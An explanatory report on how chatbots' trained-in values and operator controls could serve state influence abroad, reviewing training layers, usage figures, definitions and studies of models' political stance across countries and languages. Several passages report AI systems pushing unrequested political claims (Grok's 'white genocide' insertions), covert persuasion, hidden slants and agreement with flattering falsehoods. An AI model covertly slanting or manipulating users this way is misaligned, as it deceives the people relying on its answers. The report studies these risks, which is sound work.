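# Geopolitical influence through the values built into AI chatbots

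## How chatbots are trained, who controls their answers and how many people use them

An AI chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. People use chatbots to write letters, fix code and plan meals, and also to ask about elections, wars and governments. Chatbots from different countries may describe the same political event differently, and so may a single chatbot when asked in different languages. A state would gain geopolitical influence through chatbots if people abroad were swayed by answers from models whose values or political leanings suit that state. Those leanings may be deliberate or an unintended by-product of how developers make the models.

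A chatbot writes its answers using a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The model takes in text and calculates a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Because each pick is partly random, the same question can get somewhat different answers even when nobody has changed anything.

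Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a protest that a government banned and asks whether the ban was right. Several parties can affect the reply, some more quickly than others, and the user is unlikely to notice most of them.

### From base model to chat model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over a very large collection of web pages, books, news and code. At each step, the training software compares the model's prediction with the actual next word and shifts the parameters slightly to make that word more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to answer questions. Given the protest question, a base model might produce five more essay questions, an angry reader's comment or the opening of an editorial, since all of these follow such sentences on the web. Its output roughly reflects how often writers in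 the training data called bans like this one unlawful and how often they called them necessary, and that balance can differ between languages.

The developer controls the pretraining text by choosing and filtering it. Anyone who can publish enough text, including a government, also has some control, though less. Both can change a model only slowly, because pretraining a large model takes weeks or months and a change in the text affects only the next model. Users cannot inspect the text because developers seldom release it, and even a complete list of sources would not show which side of the protest question the text favours on balance.

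Post-training turns the base model into a chat model. The developer usually starts with example conversations, which teach the model the form of a helpful reply, and then trains it on preferences. The model writes several answers to the same question, a human rater or another model marks the best one, and reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters to make similar answers more likely. Asked about the protest, the model might call the ban a breach of the right to assemble in one answer, set out the government's grounds and the critics' objections in another, and decline to comment in a third. Over thousands of comparisons, the raters' preference becomes the model's usual stance, which here means the side its answers take on a political question, state or leader. The model can also learn to refuse such questions if the raters prefer refusals.

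Developers have much more control over post-training than over pretraining, because they choose the raters and write their instructions. The raters also have some influence, though they probably don't think of it as political. A round of post-training can take days or weeks, and a developer can repeat it on the same base model. Users can't tell from a cautious answer whether it came from the balance of the pretraining text or from a rule that the company gave its raters.

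Many developers also write down principles for a model to follow, such as not volunteering opinions on contested political matters or treating certain rights as settled. These principles affect answers only when raters or a grading model use them to score answers during post-training, or when the company pastes parts of them into the instructions for a conversation. Managers can rewrite a principle in an afternoon, perhaps under pressure from a government, but if the principle works through training, the change does not affect answers until the company trains the model again. Some developers publish their principles, which lets users read how the company intends the model to handle questions like the one on the protest, but does not let them check whether the model complies.

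A chatbot can acquire an ideological view without its developers having a political motive. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) lists the selection of training data and post-training interventions among the design choices that can introduce such a view, intentionally or inadvertently. Researchers can investigate where in training a national leaning arises by comparing a base model with the chat model made from it.

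### Control during the conversation

Once training ends, the parameters stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. The company running the chatbot can still change the answer about the protest by changing the text sent along with the question.

Before the user's first message, the software inserts hidden instructions called the system prompt. It typically gives the date, the chatbot's name, a tone to adopt and some rules. An instruction to present both sides of political disputes, or to avoid discussing a certain country's leaders, would change the chatbot's replies immediately. The company that runs the chatbot can edit the system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model, and can use different versions in different countries. Other businesses that build products on the model add their own instructions. Some companies publish their system prompts, but most users never see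 the instructions used in their conversations. Asking the chatbot to repeat its instructions is an unreliable way to learn them, because the reply may be incomplete or invented.

Many chatbots search the web to answer questions about recent events. The software sends a query to a search engine and copies passages from the results into the model's input, and the model writes its answer largely from those passages. If the top results about a protest are government press releases, the answer will probably lean on the government's account, even if the model's training favoured a different one. The chatbot's operator decides which search engine to use and which sites to exclude. Publishers can also influence answers quickly, because a page published in the morning can be used in an answer that afternoon. Search is the part of the process that users can inspect best, because chatbots often link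 to the pages they draw on, though the links do not show what the search engine ranked lower or left out.

People already use ChatGPT heavily for search. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's volume of search-like queries at about 20 percent of Google's. It summarizes an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT at the American company OpenAI. The company counts a search each time a user's question triggers one, so the comparison depends partly on its own definition.

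The last layer is filters, which are separate programs that check the question before it reaches the main model or the answer before it reaches the user. Some are simple lists of forbidden words, and others are smaller models. A filter might block the protest question because it contains the name of a banned movement. The operator can add a name within minutes, and a government with legal power over the operator can order it to do so. Users may notice a filter if a half-written answer vanishes or the same stock sentence keeps appearing. Otherwise, a filter's refusal looks much like one the model learned in training.

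The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) shows how little an outsider can work out from a chatbot's answers alone. The board is an independent body that reviews content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook. It asked ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14 percent of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 percent of those about countries with restrictive ones. The board sent its requests from Australia, so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply to the person asking.

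The protest question asks for an opinion, and the board found no significant difference in refusal rate, the share of questions that a model declines, on opinion questions. When the models did give a view, however, they were more likely to advise against protesting where the government restricts speech, often citing the danger to the protester. That may be sensible advice for someone in the country, but it still biases the answer that a reader in Australia gets.

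The board could not say which layer was responsible. Its results could be explained by biases in the training data, side effects of post-training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of them, and it used only a small number of prompts. The models' own explanations did not help. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused to write a flyer against the king of Thailand, citing the Thai law on insulting the monarchy. Other refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, such as Xi Jinping, but the same model then wrote the flyer when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles III. A model's explanation of its output is also generated text, and the board notes that it is not a reliable account of what produced that output.

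### Whose computers the model runs on

When someone uses ChatGPT or the app of the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model runs on servers that its maker controls. The maker therefore controls every stage that shapes an answer, from the pretraining text to the last filter. It can change the model's answer about a protest for all users overnight, and change it back the next day.

With an open-weight model, that control is split between the developer and whoever runs the model. The developer publishes the model's parameters (the "weights"), and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The weights carry the effects of pretraining and post-training, but the download doesn't include the developer's system prompt, search engine or filters, so whoever runs the copy supplies their own or does without. A newspaper in another country that installs an open-weight chat model therefore gets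 whatever stance the training produced, including any habit of refusing to discuss certain subjects, but none of the filtering in the developer's own app.

The Oversight Board tested ten models, including DeepSeek's, through interfaces that Google and Microsoft sell to businesses. The models ran mostly on servers in the United States. Such a test is good evidence of what is in a model's parameters, but much weaker evidence of what a user of DeepSeek's own app would see. Studies of the same model can disagree simply because the model was accessed in different ways.

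The maker of an open-weight model cannot edit a copy that somebody has already downloaded, so a stance in the parameters persists for as long as people use that version. The person running the copy can train it further, which may weaken the original stance, replace it or leave it untouched. People who use the resulting derivative model may not know whose model it is based on. Nobody can identify a political view by reading billions of parameters, but outsiders can question an open-weight model as often as they like, without the maker's knowledge and on a version that will not change during the test.

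### How many people use chatbots, and for what

ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported more than one billion weekly active users for its products. In early December, *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, cited a Bloomberg report on a company briefing that put ChatGPT's weekly users above 1.2 billion, including more than 100 million who pay. The February figure was 900 million.

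Google's Gemini app has also reached a billion users, according to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) specifies that this is a monthly count, so it is not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one. Adding the two would also count many people twice. Other people encounter a language model without opening a chatbot. Google says that AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results, have over 2.5 billion monthly users, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*.

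More than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Relative growth since July 2023 has been fastest in Africa and Asia. This matters for the protest question because the prompt language, the language in which the user writes, can change the answer. Buyl and colleagues found that when the same model described the same political figures in different languages, its descriptions reflected different values.

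Most messages have nothing to do with politics. OpenAI automatically sorts ChatGPT messages into three categories: "asking" (the user seeks information or advice to be better informed or make better decisions; OpenAI, 2026), "doing" (the user wants a task performed) and "expressing" (the user wants neither information nor a task performed). *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's global shares as 42.1 percent asking, 39.8 percent doing and 18.1 percent expressing. Outside work, asking is the largest category, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

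The 42 percent is the best available figure for information and advice together, but it covers only ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out accounts that organisations manage. The share also depends heavily on the sample. Ma and colleagues applied the same three categories to 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users got free access in return for sharing their logs, and classed only 13.9 percent as asking. WildChat's users chose to take part, and the chats date from 2023 to 2025, so OpenAI's sample is the better guide to ordinary use.

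OpenAI's topic categories include writing, practical guidance and technical help but not politics, so a question about a banned protest falls under a general category for specific information. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) provides some national evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where personal use makes up 55 to 64 percent of conversations. Health and wellness are a major part of personal use in all four countries, and current affairs stand out in Nigeria.

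In July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*. If 42 percent of those messages asked for information or advice, ChatGPT received about a billion such requests a day. If only one in a hundred of those requests touched on politics, which is a guess, ChatGPT alone received about ten million political requests a day. The number is probably higher now because usage has grown.

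A handful of developers in the United States and China supply most of these systems. In early 2026 ChatGPT had 45.3 percent of the chatbot app market and Gemini had 25.2 percent, according to figures from the data company Apptopia reported in Fortune (2026). Anthropic, Meta and xAI are the other large American developers, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are among the main Chinese ones. Of the 19 models that Buyl and colleagues tested, six are American, four are Chinese, and nine come from Russia, France, Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They chose the models for diversity, so the panel overstates how much people use the smaller ones. Thousands of other companies build products on the same few models, so a refusal or slant that training put into a model can appear in every product built on it.

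## What makes a chatbot an instrument of state influence

A chatbot in Brazil may describe a new French law favourably because the law is good, because most French newspapers praised it, or because a French official pressured the developer. Only the last reason involves action by the French state. A chatbot is an instrument of state influence when its answers favour the state's interests, the state has some control over those answers, people abroad rely on them, and some of those people change their beliefs or choices as a result. The state must also intend this influence, since otherwise it is a side effect. If a government tries to influence people this way but changes nobody's mind, it has made a failed attempt.

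### The four conditions, and intent

A true answer can favour a state. A chatbot that correctly reports a court ruling on a disputed island, for example, helps whichever country won. Slant can therefore be detected only by comparison. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), a study of how models judge policies, keeps a policy's text the same and changes only the foreign state or bloc that supports it, so any difference in the verdict comes from the supporter's name. *Do language models favor their home countries?* distinguishes absolute bias, where one model rates some leaders above others, from relative bias, where models differ in their ratings of the same leader. A model might rate its home country's president below most foreign leaders and still rate him higher than foreign models do. Omissions count as well, since refusing to discuss a massacre helps the government that carried it out.

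A state can gain influence over a chatbot through a law, a share in the company, a subsidy that officials could withdraw, or control of the newspapers that the model learns from. Governments typically cannot develop leading models themselves, according to *Position*, a paper on how the methods for making models behave well could serve censors (Ball and Hackemann, 2026). Instead, governments work through the companies that can build these models, backed by the force of law and the power to ban alternatives.

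The litigation over TikTok produced an unusually detailed official account of a state's hold over a company. A US federal appeals court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or leave the American market (D.C. Circuit, 2024). The US government cited a 2015 Chinese law that obliges companies to support the security authorities and a 2017 law that gives the state full access to their data. It also cited a Communist Party committee inside ByteDance, headed by the company's chief editor, that had at least 138 members in 2022. ByteDance controlled TikTok's American subsidiary. A chatbot's maker could be subject to the same kinds of legal duties, party presence and parent-company control.

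The evidence about TikTok came from the US government, a rival of China's, and most of it concerned what China could do. The US government reported that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at Beijing's request, but for the United States it predicted only that ByteDance would try to comply if asked. The court gave that prediction significant weight. A definition can be stricter than a court dealing with national security. A chatbot that a state has the power to influence is a possible instrument, and it becomes an actual one when the state uses that power.

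Reliance varies by subject, and someone who asks a chatbot only for recipes does not rely on it for anything relevant to foreign policy. Who is affected may also matter more than how many. *Geopolitical alignment* points out that models already summarise briefings and draft assessments for people who work on policy, so a slant that sways a few dozen officials could matter more than one that reaches a million students.

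Official definitions of foreign influence usually include intent. The *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, defines foreign information manipulation as manipulative activity conducted in "an intentional and coordinated manner". Intent matters in practice because a developer who finds an accidental slant can try to fix it with better data without meeting resistance, but may not be allowed to fix one that its government ordered. If outsiders expose the ordered slant, the government can try something else.

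The drawback is that nobody can read intent from an answer, so the evidence has to come from laws, leaked orders, timing or strategy documents. Colville, Yang and colleagues report in *Guided Intelligence* that Chinese officials and scholars describe generative AI as a tool for external propaganda, which would spread favourable stories about China and increase its say in world affairs. This is good evidence of an ambition, but it does not show that the ambition shaped any particular answer from a Chinese chatbot. A slant that is only a side effect can also matter geopolitically, because the users it misleads are no better off than if it were deliberate.

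### Soft power, broadcasting, feeds and AI-written posts

The American political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the term "soft power" in 1990. *Soft Power and the Public Diplomacy Revisited* (Nye, 2019) defines it as "the ability to affect others to obtain the outcomes one wants" by attracting and persuading them, without coercion or payment. A country's soft power rests on its culture, values and policies. A chatbot can add to it even if its answers have no slant, because people admire the country that made something so useful.

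Some writers call the information warfare of authoritarian states "sharp power." Nye's *How Sharp Power Threatens Soft Power* defines it as the deceptive use of information for hostile purposes, and classes it as a kind of hard power. He argues that all persuasion involves some framing, but that it becomes coercive when the framing shades into deception, because the audience can no longer choose freely. He counts the Chinese news agency Xinhua's open broadcasts abroad as soft power that other countries should accept. China Radio International crossed into deception when it secretly backed 33 stations in 14 countries, an example from Nye's column in the Taipei Times (2018), and so did the CIA when it covertly funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom during the Cold War. By Nye's test, a chatbot that serves a state could be either soft power or deception, depending on what its users know.

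Foreign broadcasting, the older way to reach people abroad, is a form of state media, which *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) defines as news outlets that a national government owns, operates or heavily influences. A station sends everyone the same programme under its own name, and a critic can record it and reply, whereas a chatbot gives each person a different text. Funding a broadcaster does not by itself give a government much control over it. Nye notes, for example, that the BBC has government backing but enough independence to stay credible.

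Social media feeds are a closer precedent, because a company can quietly change what each user sees. But a feed ranks posts by other people, whom a suspicious reader can look up, whereas a chatbot writes the text itself. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the US Supreme Court described the government's fear that China could use its control over TikTok's feed to alter content "in an undetectable manner". The D.C. Circuit had accepted this as a compelling reason for the law restricting TikTok, stressing that the law was aimed at covert control and that Americans would remain free to read Chinese propaganda. The Supreme Court upheld the law because of TikTok's data collection and did not decide whether the risk of manipulation also justified it.

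Justice Neil Gorsuch was glad that it did. "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion'", he wrote, since publishers of all kinds make choices that they do not explain. Chatbot developers all do the same. Requiring that a state have a hold over the developer and intend the influence distinguishes government influence from ordinary editing, but it does not settle whether a free country may forbid government influence.

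Influence operations that use AI to write posts are different from influence through the values built into a chatbot, although news reports often mention the two together. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group, probably run by staff of a private Chinese company working for provincial governments, posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. The other produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs. Most of the posts got little or no engagement, and OpenAI found no sign that they spread beyond one platform.

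The operators used an American model to write against American policy, so the model's stance did not help them. The state appeared to control the operators rather than the model. Their audience never talked to the model, and the company that made it banned the operators' accounts. Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* finds that China and Russia mainly use AI this way, to augment methods they already had. The poor results of such campaigns are therefore weak evidence about what a state could achieve through a chatbot that people choose to consult.

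### What is particular to conversation

A conversation with a chatbot is private, and the user starts it. Broadcasters have to compete for attention, whereas somebody who types a question already wants the answer. Nye recalls the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow's remark that the most important part of international communication was "the final three feet of personal contact". A chatbot can imitate that contact at very low cost. But the state cannot choose who asks or when. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) notes that a chatbot that raises a political topic unprompted risks detection. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did this in May 2025, when it inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

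A chatbot can also answer objections, which a leaflet cannot do. Users who doubt a chatbot tend to say why, and the next reply can address the doubt. Lachman (2026) contrasts chatbots with billboards, whose motive everybody knows, and warns that a chatbot can sound like a trusted friend while adapting its pitch to what a user has told it about money, health or family. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) raises the concern that users may also be off their guard because they think of the chatbot as neutral. The same paper describes chatbots' tendency to agree with whoever is talking to them. This would hinder a government, because a slanted model might drop its position as soon as a user disagreed, unless the developer had trained the tendency out.

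Chatbot conversations leave no shared public record. Two neighbours can ask about the same war, get different answers and never find out, and a fact-checker has no published text to check. The company may keep logs, but outsiders can't read them. Users also usually can't see what sources an answer draws on, apart from any web pages it links to.

Finally, a company can change every copy of a chatbot that it hosts with one update. Users may not notice the change, whereas a newspaper that changed its position on a border overnight would have to do so in front of its readers. Updates don't reach downloaded copies, so a state can't use those copies for a sudden campaign, but they are well suited to a slant that it wants to last.

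### Invented hard cases

A local developer might train a chatbot on a country's newspapers, nearly all of which back the country's claim to an island. The chatbot then tells people abroad that the island rightfully belongs to that country. If the newspapers are free to disagree but don't, the state doesn't control them and the chatbot is not its instrument. If officials script the newspapers, the state does have control, but it acquired that control to influence its own citizens, so the slant abroad is a side effect. The chatbot would become an instrument once the state began publishing articles for developers to collect as training data. The developer could also be foreign. Zuckerman's *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party* describes research in which American chatbots repeated Chinese state propaganda without any order from a censor.

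A country's law might require a company to stop its chatbot from criticising the president, and the company might sell the same chatbot abroad because a separate foreign version would cost more. The law gives the state strong control over the chatbot, and the refusals clearly suit the president. But the influence abroad is again a side effect, because legislators wrote the law with their own citizens in mind and the company exported the chatbot unchanged to save money. The state could easily come to intend that influence, for example if the foreign ministry noticed it and forbade the company to offer an uncensored version abroad. Users would see no change in the answers.

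A government might instead give away an open-weight model named after the nation, with published principles stating that it presents the official view of the country's history and borders. The model is an instrument because the state intends the influence, and it is acceptable by Nye's test because the state hides nothing. But a foreign company could then build a homework helper on it. Colville and colleagues point out that the permissive licences of Chinese open models do not require a company to say which model it used. Under a licence like that, pupils could pick up the government's version of history without knowing whose it was, even though the state had deceived nobody. Even a label might not help much, because Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, found that a chatbot swayed Americans about equally whether they thought it was Chinese or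 American.

A chatbot owner who imposes his own views on its answers is not exercising state influence, however far those views spread, unless he also holds public office or changes the answers in return for official favours. According to Ball and Hackemann, Musk publicly promised to "fix" some of Grok's answers that he disagreed with, and its tone soon shifted. They count this as misuse because it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users, who can neither see nor contest the decision.

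Modern Diplomacy's *AI Chatbots as Digital Diplomats* (2026), an opinion piece, treats American companies' chatbots as a kind of diplomatic presence abroad, although the companies are private. That view seems too broad, since it would make almost any trusted foreign product an arm of its home government. Still, private ownership does not prove that a company is independent of its government. Ball and Hackemann report that the Trump administration has pressed American companies to bring their models into line with its agenda.

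A chatbot altered during a border crisis would be the clearest case of intent and perhaps the hardest to prove. In a hypothetical example, troops from two countries exchange fire in a disputed valley. That night, an official in one country phones a company whose chatbot is popular in the other. By morning, the company has changed the system prompt so that the chatbot describes the valley as belonging to the official's country and says that the other army fired first. The company restores the old prompt after a ceasefire two weeks later. Any effect on opinion might fade within a month, but during those two weeks people were deciding whether to flee, enlist or support a truce. The US government had a similar worry about TikTok and named Taiwan as a potential flashpoint.

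A researcher who had saved answers from the week before could show that they had changed. The company could reply that the news and the search results had changed too. That would be plausible, since *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* found that when models search state media aimed at foreign audiences, their answers on territorial disputes differ more across languages. Without the old system prompt or a record of the phone call, outsiders probably could not tell whether an order or the news had changed the answers.

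### The argument for concern

The case for concern rests on five premises. The first four correspond to the conditions in the definition, and the fifth is the reason a slanted chatbot might be worse than an openly partisan radio station, which rivals can hear and answer. The premises don't require intent, because the argument is about what states could do, and any government could later use a slant that began by accident.

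The premises must also hold for the same model and the same users. The most slanted model may have few foreign users, and those users may never ask it about politics. Evidence that supports each premise separately can therefore make the argument look stronger than it is.

1. Models from different countries give different political answers, and some favour the country they come from. The pattern is not a simple one, however: in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi Jinping.

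2. States can shape those answers through law, ownership or the text that models learn from. But the power to forbid an answer at home is a long way from the power to direct what a model tells foreigners, especially once somebody abroad has downloaded and retrained it.

3. The models reach large numbers of people in other countries, through their makers' apps or inside other companies' products. Reach is not reliance, though, and nobody asks a model that sorts invoices about Taiwan.

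4. Conversation with a chatbot changes what people believe. In everyday use it may do so very little: when Velez and colleagues had a chatbot argue covertly for eight weeks, opinions moved about a tenth as far as they did after one openly persuasive conversation.

5. The change is hard to notice and correct. Yet outsiders can put the same question to a chatbot thousands of times, and hidden rules sometimes come to light, as they did when DeepSeek's visible reasoning about Xi mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" that its final answer left out.

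## How far models from different countries differ in values and political stance

Chatbots can express general moral values, such as that divorce is acceptable, and stances on disputes between states, such as that Taiwan belongs to China. Discussions of "Chinese AI" and "American AI" often conflate the two, although tests of them give different results. In a test of 20 models' values, the Chinese models resembled Americans almost as closely as the American models did. In tests of political stance, Chinese and American models differ, sometimes greatly, but mainly on a few subjects such as Tibet and the Uyghurs. Changing the prompt language often shifts an answer as much as changing the model.

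### General moral values

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, has 36 statements about matters such as care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority, and people rate from 1 to 5 how well each one describes them. The second consists of 19 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are ever justifiable. About 1,000 people had already answered the first survey and 5,200 the second, split fairly evenly between China and the United States.

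Each model answered each survey 20 times in every condition, and the researchers averaged its ratings. They then adjusted each respondent's ratings to average zero, so that a respondent who gave high marks to everything would not look unusual. They compared each model with each person using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two respondents' ratings follow exactly the same pattern, 0 when the patterns are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

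All 20 models resembled the American respondents more than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to Chinese people was about 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the researchers found no difference between Chinese and American models. Giving the models the surveys in Chinese, or telling them that they were Chinese, moved their answers slightly towards those of Chinese respondents but left most of the gap.

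A few items accounted for much of the result. Models and Americans gave high ratings to statements about caring for others, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Models and Americans also rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

The moral questionnaire does not distinguish the two publics very well. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. But every model leaned towards the Americans much more strongly than that, so the questionnaire's weakness does not account for the result. The main analysis of the World Values Survey also left out five models, three American and two Chinese, because they declined some questions every time. Its 19 questions were about personal conduct. The survey's questions on political systems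 were unusable because there were no Chinese answers to compare with, so the study provides little evidence about political values.

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026). They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debating website Kialo. They scored the answers on six scales that the psychologist Geert Hofstede devised to compare national cultures, covering traits such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. On all six, the Chinese models (questioned in Chinese) differed from the American models (questioned in English) in the same direction as Chinese people differ from Americans. For example, the American models generally supported a ban on unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended to oppose it.

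For this comparison, though, the researchers kept only the statements that the two groups of models answered differently, then stretched the scores to fill a scale from 0 to 100. The resulting scores can show the direction of a difference but not its size. Two models could agree on nine out of ten statements and still look like opposites if only the tenth was scored.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Chinese models may give American-style answers to most moral questions and lean towards Chinese norms on the rest. That would also fit the small effect of model origin that Haslett and colleagues found on the World Values Survey. Both studies tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model whose answers resembled those of Americans in the first study and closely followed Chinese norms in the second.

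### Stance towards states and leaders

In a 2026 study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The prompts were plain, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden," and didn't ask for opinions. In a new conversation, the researchers showed each description to the model that had written it and asked it to rate what the writer probably thought of the person, from very negative to very positive. Having models grade their own text is a weakness, because a model that habitually praises a leader may grade its praise as neutral.

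The researchers compared Chinese models questioned in Chinese with American models questioned in English. Most of the people whom the American models described much more favourably were Hong Kong opposition politicians or Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably. Because both the model and the language differ in this comparison, it shows how far apart two users' answers can be but not how much model origin contributes. When the researchers compared regions across all six languages, models from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, rather than China, differed most from the rest. They gave lower ratings to figures associated with human rights, equality and minorities.

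*Do language models favor their home countries?* had four models rate six leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, foreign policy, human rights and the environment. All four rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably. Three models rated Xi Jinping unfavourably, while DeepSeek rated him favourably overall but slightly below neutral on human rights. Xi's rating rose when the researchers asked in Chinese.

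However, models did not always favour their own country's leader. The French model Mistral rated Macron no higher than the others did, and Grok rated Zelenskyy highly even though its owner, Elon Musk, had criticised him. The ratings seem to matter for accuracy, since GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek agreed more often with flattering falsehoods about leaders they rated more favourably.

Lim and Röttger (2026) made the most detailed comparison of stance in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*. They sorted about 13,400 news articles into 60 issues, half from American coverage of China and half from Chinese coverage of the United States. They inserted each issue into 100 everyday writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or an outline for a report. They framed each issue in three ways and used two languages, which produced 36,000 prompts for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers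 into five grades of stance plus refusals, and its labels mostly matched those of human readers. The statistical tests appear to use a third of the answers, 12,000 per model.

The percentages for the China-related issues were as follows. "Wholly favourable" means that the text did not mention any opposing view.

| Model and prompt language | Wholly favourable | Mostly favourable | Neutral | Mostly critical | Wholly critical | Refused |
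|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, English | 6.3 | 6.5 | 58.4 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen-3, Chinese | 29.5 | 9.5 | 44.9 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 10.9 | 5.2 | 49.4 | 23.1 | 11.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Chinese | 30.2 | 7.8 | 43.4 | 11.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.3, English | 7.0 | 4.9 | 46.9 | 19.5 | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.3, Chinese | 16.7 | 5.3 | 43.8 | 17.8 | 14.8 | 1.6 |
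| GPT-4o-mini, English | 6.0 | 5.2 | 54.0 | 21.5 | 11.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Chinese | 22.1 | 9.2 | 49.9 | 13.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |

On China in general, DeepSeek was about as critical as GPT-4o-mini in English, with 34 percent of its answers mostly or wholly critical, against 33 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Both were less critical in Chinese, at 15 percent for DeepSeek and 18 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Llama was more critical than either in both languages, at 40 percent in English and 33 percent in Chinese. DeepSeek's share of wholly favourable answers rose from 10.9 percent in English to 30.2 percent in Chinese, and Llama's rose from 7.0 to 16.7 percent.

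On issues related to the United States, the share of critical answers from both Chinese models rose from 19 percent in English to 30 percent in Chinese, while the American models became slightly less critical. These totals only roughly show how models treat the United States, because the list of issues includes topics such as China's partnership with Russia, where a favourable answer does not favour the United States.

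### How large the gaps are

Lim and Röttger measured the gap between two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If someone draws one answer at random from an equal mix of DeepSeek's English and Chinese answers, the divergence is the average amount of information that the answer's label, such as "mostly critical", gives about its language. The divergence ranges from 0, when the two sets have identical shares of each label, to 1 bit, when they have no labels in common, so the label always identifies the language.

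To calculate it, let *p* be the share of a label in the first set, *q* its share in the second and *m* the average of the two. The divergence is then a sum over all the labels:

$$D = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i} + q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{m_i}\right)$$

For DeepSeek's wholly favourable answers on China, *p* is 0.109, *q* is 0.302 and *m* is 0.2055. The first term is 0.109 × log₂(0.109 / 0.2055), or about −0.0997, and the second is 0.302 × log₂(0.302 / 0.2055), or about 0.1677. Half their sum is 0.0340. Repeating this for the other labels gives:

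| DeepSeek's answers on China | English (*p*) | Chinese (*q*) | Average (*m*) | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly favourable | 0.109 | 0.302 | 0.2055 | 0.0340 |
| Mostly favourable | 0.052 | 0.078 | 0.0650 | 0.0019 |
| Neutral | 0.494 | 0.434 | 0.4640 | 0.0014 |
| Mostly critical | 0.231 | 0.112 | 0.1715 | 0.0152 |
| Wholly critical | 0.110 | 0.036 | 0.0730 | 0.0142 |
| Refused | 0.005 | 0.037 | 0.0210 | 0.0099 |
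| Total | | | | 0.0766 |

The total is about 0.077 bits. Someone guessing the language from the label alone would be right at best about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

Lim and Röttger made such comparisons issue by issue and found an average divergence of 0.0663 between prompt languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models. If there were only two possible answers, for and against, a divergence of 0.066 bits would correspond to a shift from 65–35 in favour to 65–35 against, and 0.056 bits to a shift from 64–36 in favour to 64–36 against. The paper does not give the base of its logarithms, and if they are natural logarithms, each of these majorities would be about three points larger.

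These gaps are noticeable, but the two sets of answers still overlap a great deal. The difference between the averages is statistically significant but small, at about an eighth of the typical spread between issues. It would be safer to say that language and origin matter about equally than that language matters more.

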